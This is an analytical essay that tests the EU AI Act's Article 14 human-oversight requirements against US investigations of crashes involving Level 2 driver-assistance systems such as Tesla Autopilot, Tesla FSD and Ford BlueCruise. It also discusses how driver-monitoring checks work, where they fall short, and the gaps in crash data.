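# Human-oversight requirements in AI law, tested against the record of Level 2 driver assistance

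## What the oversight statutes require and what Level 2 driving is

In AI law, human oversight is the duty to keep a person in a position to watch an automated system, correct its output and stop it when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out a detailed version of this duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older, narrower rule. Countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements.

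Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example. Carmakers have sold such systems for about a decade, so many ordinary people have already done a job close to the one Article 14 describes, supervising a machine that usually works and noticing when it doesn't. US investigators have documented the crashes in detail. The main reason to look at these drivers is that Article 14 has no record yet.

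### The SAE levels and the Level 2 driver

The levels come from a classification that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 2014. It sorts automated features by who does which part of the "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving, excluding choices such as where to go and when to leave. The version in SAE's *J3016* (2021) divides the work roughly as follows.

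| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, under set conditions | System | A user who must take over when asked |
| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | System |
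| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The important change is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", whereas at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, tells readers that at the lower levels they are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

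Under SAE International's definition of Level 2, the driver does whatever part of the driving the system does not, supervises the system and intervenes as necessary, decides when switching it on or off is appropriate, and immediately takes over all of the driving whenever the situation requires it. The system steers, controls speed and disengages when the driver tells it to. A Level 3 system must also detect when it has failed or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and issue a timely request to intervene. SAE lists no such request for Level 2. A Level 2 car may well sound warnings, but the driver cannot count on one and may learn of a failure only by seeing it happen.

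In Level 2 driving, the same person is the customer and the safety backup. SAE Update (2022), SAE's magazine, observed that advertising tends to present Level 2 as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves the monotony of driving, and that the latest systems allow hands-free driving. The driver must still monitor the system and handle the rest of safe driving. A feature that provides much of that relief probably also makes attention harder to sustain.

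The level describes what a driver is supposed to do. SAE derives the roles from the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of what a given user does. The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, and stops monitoring the road. That person "still has the role of driver, even while they are neglecting it". This is a sensible way to classify systems, and SAE expressly declines to call it a safety standard, but it means that the label "Level 2" is not evidence that the driver is watching the road.

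### Which AI systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, provided the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates creditworthiness, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically from their faces).

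An Annex III system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account whether a person could override the system's decision. The law thus gives some credit for the possibility of an override before anyone has shown that people use it well.

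The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in the course of personal, non-professional activity. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is therefore a deployer, but a private motorist is not. Most of the Act, including Article 14, applies to cars only indirectly, through vehicle-approval law. The Level 2 driver is therefore an analogue for the Article 14 overseer, the person a deployer assigns to monitor a system and correct or stop it.

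### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text.

The central requirement, in paragraph 1, is that providers design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The duty applies to the system's design and concerns what a person could do with the system. The word "effectively" is undefined.

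Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements have been applied, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 9, on risk management, sets a fairly clear order: providers first remove or reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. The overseer is left with the errors that remain, and there is no reason to expect those to be easy to spot.

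The aim extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. It is easy to foresee that a supervisor's attention will drift after hours of correct outputs, but whether this counts as misuse in the legal sense is an open question.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that flags uncertain results. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a caseworker reads every file before signing.

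Paragraph 4 lists five capabilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that it enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
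- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Much of this also describes the Level 2 driver's role. Monitoring under (a) corresponds to the driver's supervision of the car, and the choice under (d) corresponds to the driver's judgement about when to engage the feature. Point (b) has no counterpart in SAE's list of the driver's jobs, and it requires only that the overseer stay aware of the bias, not that the bias shrink.

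The two cases differ on point (e), because the ability to stop the system is a much weaker safeguard in a car than in a benefits office. A Level 2 system disengages as soon as the driver asks, but the car is still moving at full speed and is safe only if the driver takes control. When an official stops a program that ranks benefit claims, the claims sit in a queue. Delay can hurt the claimants, but the official usually has time to think.

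*Recital 73*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that systems should include mechanisms to help them decide "if, when and how to intervene". That phrase comes closer than anything in paragraph 4 to saying that the hard part of the job is knowing when to act.

Paragraph 5 adds that a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital justifies this by citing the significant consequences of an incorrect match. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a wrong match in those areas can do a great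 deal of damage. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, but not to record how often they were right.

### When the duty applies

High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European Union legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products.

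Even then, the rules will not cover every system. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office could therefore run an older tool for more than three years from now without meeting Article 14.

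No regulator has fined a provider under Article 14, and no court has ruled on what "effectively overseen" requires, because the obligation is not yet in force. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already published a guideline on the article.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", the practical dispute is over how much a human reviewer must contribute before a decision falls outside the rule.

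### Presence and effectiveness

A rule about human oversight can require presence or effectiveness. An organisation meets a presence requirement by assigning a person, training that person or providing a control, whatever the person then achieves. It meets an effectiveness requirement only when someone shows that the person reduces errors or harm. An office with a trained reviewer and an override button meets a presence requirement before the reviewer has checked any outputs. It would need a measure such as the reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, to meet an effectiveness requirement.

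*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to audit compliance, ranging from checklists to experiments. Its sample checklist items follow Article 14 of the EU AI Act almost word for word. An auditor would confirm that the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

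Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the second approach is difficult. Experiments cost money and need specialist staff, results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of personnel. For some harms, such as unfairness, there is no agreed correct answer to score the overseer against. They suggest combining the methods, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. But they warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

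Article 14 supports both readings. It supports the effectiveness reading with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, the aim of preventing or minimising risk in paragraph 2, and the requirement in paragraph 3 that measures match the risks. Article 9 also supports this reading. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and to ensure through testing that the systems comply with all the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. A regulator could fairly argue that a provider who has never measured whether people can catch the system's errors has not tested for compliance with Article 14.

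The presence reading rests on the verbs. Systems must be such that people *can* oversee them, oversight shall *aim* to reduce risk, and the provider must see that overseers are *enabled*, a duty softened further by "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also requires no accuracy figure for the overseer, whereas Article 15 obliges providers to declare the AI system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The effectiveness reading fits the stated purpose better, since an overseer who catches nothing does not minimise risk. But the presence reading is far cheaper to audit, and organisations have a strong incentive to settle for it where standards are late or vague.

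Two examples show why the choice matters. A driver is on a motorway with a Level 2 system engaged when a truck stops in the lane ahead, and the car does not slow down. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car 200 metres away will reach the truck in six to seven seconds, and braking takes up much of that distance. The driver has read the manual, has a brake pedal and has been in charge the whole time. In a benefits office, a caseworker is about to approve the fortieth algorithmic recommendation of the day. The previous thirty-nine looked fine. This one is wrong, but the screen looks the same as before. The caseworker is trained, has the authority to refuse and could spend ten minutes on the file if the workload allowed it.

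The driver has almost no time to react, but the truck is in plain view and the driver's own life is at stake. The caseworker has time, but may see no sign of a mistake and may never find out about it. Both fully satisfy a requirement that a human be present. The remaining questions are how often people in these positions catch errors, and whether a statute can make them catch more of them.

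## What US investigators found when drivers had to supervise Autopilot

Two US agencies have investigated how people supervise Level 2 systems. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, searches for defects across whole fleets and can seek recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs individual crashes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The largest body of evidence comes from NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

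### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA opened inquiry EA22-002 in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. It covered about two million Teslas and followed an earlier inquiry into crashes involving emergency responders. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on during or leading up to the crash.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two rounds of crash reviews. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators examined data logs, video from the cars' cameras, and event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking around the moment of a crash. For 510 crashes over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. The second round is therefore weaker evidence, although NHTSA drew similar conclusions from both.

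NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes, according to its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of these, and 131 had too little data to judge. In another 81, Autopilot was not fully on or the crash was unrelated to the subject of the inquiry. The remaining 112 include 75 crashes with a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system. Investigators sorted the 467 crashes they kept as follows.

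| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | 211 | 13 | The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of traction | 145 | 0 | The car lost grip with Autosteer on, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane |
| Inadvertent steering override | 111 | 0 | The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently without the driver realising, while cruise control stayed on |

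The frontal collisions killed 14 people. According to NHTSA, they were severe because neither the car nor the driver brakes when the car meets something it cannot handle and the driver is not paying attention, so the car hits at close to full speed.

The override crashes involved confusion about who was steering. Of the 55 that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's input cancelled Autosteer. In the loss-of-traction crashes, the car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so paying closer attention at that moment would probably have helped little. The driver had a better chance to avoid the crash earlier, by following Tesla's recommendation not to use Autosteer on slippery roads. Article 14 likewise lets the person overseeing an AI system decide not to use it.

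### How long the hazard was in view

Investigators had enough data on 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the detailed round to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The last column below converts those times into distances travelled at 110 kilometres an hour, about 31 metres a second.

| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 110 km/h |
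|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | Over 300 metres |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | About 150 to 300 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | About 60 to 150 metres |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 60 metres |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was in view for at least five seconds, which is enough for an alert driver to stop, with little to spare. If the obstacle is stationary and the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, then brakes firmly on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), the car travels 46 metres before braking begins and 67 metres while braking. That uses 113 of the 153 metres available.

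The same arithmetic gives the time budget, the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers 67 metres in 2.2 seconds, so a driver who relies on braking alone has only the first 2.8 of the five seconds to notice the hazard, decide to act and reach the pedal. Where the hazard was in view for less than two seconds, the driver could not have stopped in time, but NHTSA notes that prompt action could still have made the crash less severe.

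NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. One example is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y struck and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time to avoid the first crash, and to avoid the second or at least reduce the harm.

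NHTSA infers that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, which is the most natural reading, particularly for the 19 crashes with ten seconds or more of warning. However, NHTSA measures that time from when the hazard comes into view, and a supervising driver must also detect that the car is not going to respond. A driver who has watched Autopilot brake for hundreds of trucks may wait for it to brake for this one, and may realise only in the last moments that it won't. The published percentages combine drivers who never braked with drivers who braked in the final second, so they do not separate two failures of supervision, looking away and waiting too long.

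According to NHTSA, the drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". They would also have counted as supervising under a rule that required only a driver's presence.

### Weak checks on a permissive system

NHTSA considered driver carelessness only part of the explanation for these crashes. It tested vehicles and asked other manufacturers for information about their Level 2 systems. It then compared how each system shared control with the driver, where it operated, how easily a driver could switch it on and how it checked the driver's attention. The agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with permissive operation.

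Autopilot was easy to switch on and did most of the steering, which gave drivers less to do and more reason to trust it, yet it lacked a strict check on their attention. The argument depends on this combination, because either might be tolerable without the other. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

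NHTSA concluded that the mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The AI Act uses a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Applying US vehicle-safety law, NHTSA counted drivers' wandering attention as foreseeable misuse and treated the problem as a product defect. Tesla accepted in its December 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient to prevent misuse in certain circumstances.

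The comparison with other makers is a judgement about design, and the two closing documents give no crash rates or test scores for the other systems. The documents support the claim that Autopilot's design was unusual, but they don't show how many crashes a different design would have prevented.

### The NTSB's crash investigations

The NTSB had described the same failure years earlier. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a highway barrier while the driver was probably distracted by a phone game. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 hit a crossing truck much as the Model S had, about ten seconds after the driver switched on Autopilot.

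In all three investigations, the NTSB cited the driver's overreliance on the automation and faulted Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention. It also blamed the two truck drivers in Florida for failing to give way. The Warrenton crash followed the same pattern as the Williston crash seven years earlier.

These were all Teslas, so the problem might have been peculiar to one manufacturer. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. The two crashes killed three people. Neither car's data showed any braking or steering by the driver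 or the system before impact.

Moments before each crash, the car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicle, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Those cars may also have blocked the Ford drivers' view until they moved aside. The Ford driver in San Antonio repeatedly looked at the car's infotainment screen, and brief glances back at the road were enough to reset the distraction alert's timer. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, had probably been using a phone, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

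Above 65 miles an hour, the Fords' adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Both cars were travelling faster than 70. Ford chose this design because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles to the sensors at long range, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The limitation would have been hard for the drivers to discover. The owner's manual said that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system and that drivers must keep their eyes on the road, but it did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour cut-off. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react reliably in such conditions.

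The NTSB found that the drivers in both crashes relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio crash is better evidence because it is hard to tell how much BlueCruise contributed in Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk, speeding and on a phone, and might well have crashed an ordinary car. Two crashes are too few to compare Ford's system with Tesla's, but they show that a camera pointed at the driver's face does not by itself prevent the kind of failure NHTSA found with Autopilot.

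### Full Self-Driving and the crash reports of 2026

Federal investigators have recently focused mostly on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets, junctions and turns. Despite the name, Tesla classifies it as Level 2. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, there were three federal inquiries into FSD by March 2026. One examines Tesla's crash reporting, and the other two bear directly on whether a person can supervise the system.

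The more advanced of the two investigations concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and the opening document, NHTSA (2026), adds six more incidents for review. Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage required before NHTSA can seek a recall.

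It was still at that stage in July, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla for more data. That letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had made the system ineffective, or that they needed to intervene. Even an attentive driver might not have realized the system was impaired, because a driver can see fog but has no direct way of knowing how much the cameras detect through it.

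NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the other inquiry, into cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In some incidents the car stopped at a red light and then drove off while the light was still red, and in others it changed into an opposing lane with little notice. NHTSA is asking whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, and whether such sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, even a driver who never looks away may be unable to prevent the harm. As a follow-up in December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) sought details from Tesla about how FSD responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

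NHTSA finds many of these cases through its Standing General Order, which has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since 2021. The current *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a manufacturer to report when a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the agency will receive about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year from about 43 manufacturers.

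Tesla's monthly count of crash reports has risen during 2026. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) lists 135 reports for March, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July. Four of the July crashes were fatal. Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" in all four but withheld the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Lambert matched the reports to public accounts of the crashes. In one, in Maryland, a Tesla turned left across a motorcycle's path and three people died.

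Further cases followed in the autumn. One Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey (Lambert, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026), and another crossed a highway median in the same state (Lambert, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more deadly crashes from the federal filings. Because the narratives are withheld, outsiders cannot tell what these drivers saw or whether they tried to intervene.

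Early accounts can also be wrong about what the system was doing. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB then found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. NHTSA was also investigating in July, when Campbell (2026) reported the NTSB's finding in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Taking control by mistake is also a failure of supervision, but a different one from never watching the road.

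### Why the record gives no failure rate

All of this evidence comes from cases where something went wrong. When a driver notices a hazard, brakes and carries on, there is usually no report. After some respondents to a consultation asked for wider reporting, NHTSA declined in May 2026 to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on industry. The share of hazards that drivers caught is therefore unknown. The 211 frontal collisions that investigators saw could have occurred whether drivers caught 99 hazards for every one they missed or caught none.

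NHTSA's filtering also affects the visibility figures. It removed crashes in which another vehicle was at fault, probably including some in which a car cut in without warning. The closing summary even describes the frontal category as collisions that left an attentive driver adequate time to avoid or mitigate the crash. The finding that drivers had five seconds' warning in 54% of crashes therefore can't be applied to all Autopilot crashes. There is also no matching analysis of Teslas under manual control. People hit clearly visible objects in ordinary cars too, and these figures alone cannot show how much more often they do so when supervising.

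The number of crashes is uncertain because the data is incomplete. For the most part, Tesla receives data automatically only when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to transmit anything. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so their systems may look safer than they are. The NTSB found that Ford's telemetry did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. In the FSD visibility inquiry, NHTSA thought that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

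Manufacturers also do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla's reports rose from 135 in March to 236 in July, which could mean that the system became more dangerous, that people used it more, or both. The NHTSA notice describes the reports as an early-warning mechanism for defects and says they cannot currently support "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

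Tesla does publish favourable comparisons. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, cites a claim by Tesla's chief financial officer that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and a chart from Elon Musk showing 85% fewer crashes. Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, the senators identify several problems with the method:

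- Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas the federal rule uses 30.
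- Its telemetry can miss a crash that destroys the equipment needed to report it.

The first two clearly favour Tesla. The third is less clear-cut, because a 30-second window also includes crashes that happened well after the driver resumed control. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* summarises the Reuters finding as a threefold inflation of Tesla's figures. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Reuters also interviewed former Tesla workers who labelled driving video, and that seven of them would not trust FSD to drive them. Their distrust is understandable, but people whose job includes reviewing failures are not well placed to judge how rare failures are. Tesla's figures do not establish that FSD is safer than ordinary driving, though none of this proves that it is more dangerous.

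When NHTSA closed its Autopilot inquiry, it said that gaps in Tesla's telemetry left the true crash rate uncertain and that Tesla was unaware of some crashes, including severe ones. The agency had examined how each crash unfolded, including how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver could reasonably have avoided it, rather than simply comparing report counts. That is a sound basis for finding a defect, because a regulator can show that a design repeatedly lets supervision fail without knowing the rate of failure. The same evidence would not support a claim that most drivers supervise badly.

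In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could eventually help produce a proper crash rate. But even an accurate crash rate would describe the car and driver together. One system might make a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and have drivers who catch 99% of them, while another makes an error every 500,000 miles and has drivers who catch half. Both would crash once every million miles, although the first group of drivers is far better at supervising. Telling the two apart would require counting the errors that drivers caught as well as those they missed.

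## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

Carmakers cannot measure attention directly, so their systems measure behaviour that usually goes with it, such as a hand on the wheel or a face turned towards the road. Engineers call this driver engagement monitoring. When the behaviour lapses, the car warns the driver. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car may slow down and block the driver from using the system again. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA investigated had satisfied Tesla's version of these checks.

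### Steering torque

For years, Autopilot relied on a sensor that measured torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The system treated slight turns as a sign that the driver's hands were in place. The best study of how this works in practice is *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded the drivers' hands, faces and surroundings. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention alerts.

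The sensor made mistakes in both directions. In 52% of the initial alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough. Drivers also silenced 126 alerts by moving the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee. They could also silence an alert with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. Autopilot treated this input as equivalent to torque, even though the same control operates the central display.

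Even a perfect hand detector would give only weak evidence of attention, because inattentive drivers can hold the wheel too. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 drivers are not paying attention, and 90% of the attentive drivers and 70% of the inattentive ones pass the check. Then 63 attentive and 21 inattentive drivers pass, so 25% of those who pass are inattentive, only slightly less than the 30% among all drivers. Any check that inattentive people can easily pass has the same weakness.

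Drivers can also learn to pass attention checks more often. Autopilot's alert read "apply slight turning force to steering wheel", and doing so cleared the alert whether or not the driver looked up.

### Cameras that track head and gaze

A camera pointed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of attention than a check for hands on the wheel, since it can detect someone holding the wheel while looking down at a phone. Its limits depend on how the software interprets a glance. The two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise exposed two separate gaps in this kind of monitoring.

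In San Antonio, the driver spent the last five seconds alternating between the infotainment screen and the road. According to the NTSB, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count, so he could have continued this way indefinitely without another alert. In the previous half-minute, he had looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds in total and received two alerts.

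The Philadelphia driver also failed to respond, but her data looked better because the system classified her gaze as directed at the windshield throughout the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put a test driver in the same model with a phone in that position. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", because the camera is on the steering column and has no view of anything between the wheel and the windshield.

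Better rules can close some of these gaps. Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, expects top-rated cars to detect when a driver's repeated glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, and to reset the count only after the driver looks ahead for two seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to reset it. EU law now requires distraction warnings in new cars, while the United States has no performance standard for driver-monitoring systems. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to set one that covers accumulated glances away from the road and phones held in the driver's line of sight.

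No rule about where drivers look would catch a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that even with your eyes on the road "you can be a million miles away in your head".

### Warnings and lockouts

In the Model 3 study, Autopilot first warned drivers silently, with an icon, a short message and a flashing blue light. It then sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous tone while the car slowed down and made Autosteer unavailable for the rest of the trip. When the warnings escalated, the silent stage lasted 13 seconds on average and up to about 15. A silent icon is of little use to a driver who is looking elsewhere, and at 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds.

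The alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the display. Mueller and colleagues estimated that drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before an initial alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

A warning of this kind depends on how long the driver has failed the check, not on whether a hazard is approaching. IIHS expects a car to start a combined alert, such as a sound and a visual message, within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. In 90 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was in view for less than ten seconds. A driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared could therefore hit it before the IIHS standard required the combined alert to start. These warnings can shorten long lapses, but they offer much less protection against a short lapse that begins as a hazard appears.

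A lockout penalizes only drivers who ignore the warnings, so those who always respond in time never face one. In the study, four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, so these drivers probably learned from the penalty.

### What drivers learn from the warnings

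Over the month, the Model 3 drivers' estimated rate of initial alerts rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while their rate of escalated alerts fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. A manager who looked only at the escalated alerts would conclude that the drivers had become more careful.

But the video showed that, around the initial alerts, drivers had no hands on the wheel for a share of time 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares of time they spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the timing of the warnings and used the gaps between them for other activities.

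The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and all were new to both the car and Autopilot. Darkness, sunglasses and other problems left about a third of the initial alerts without usable gaze data. The researchers analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, and did not measure the effect on crashes. More frequent short lapses could be safer than fewer long ones, but they could also become so common that the attention between them adds little safety.

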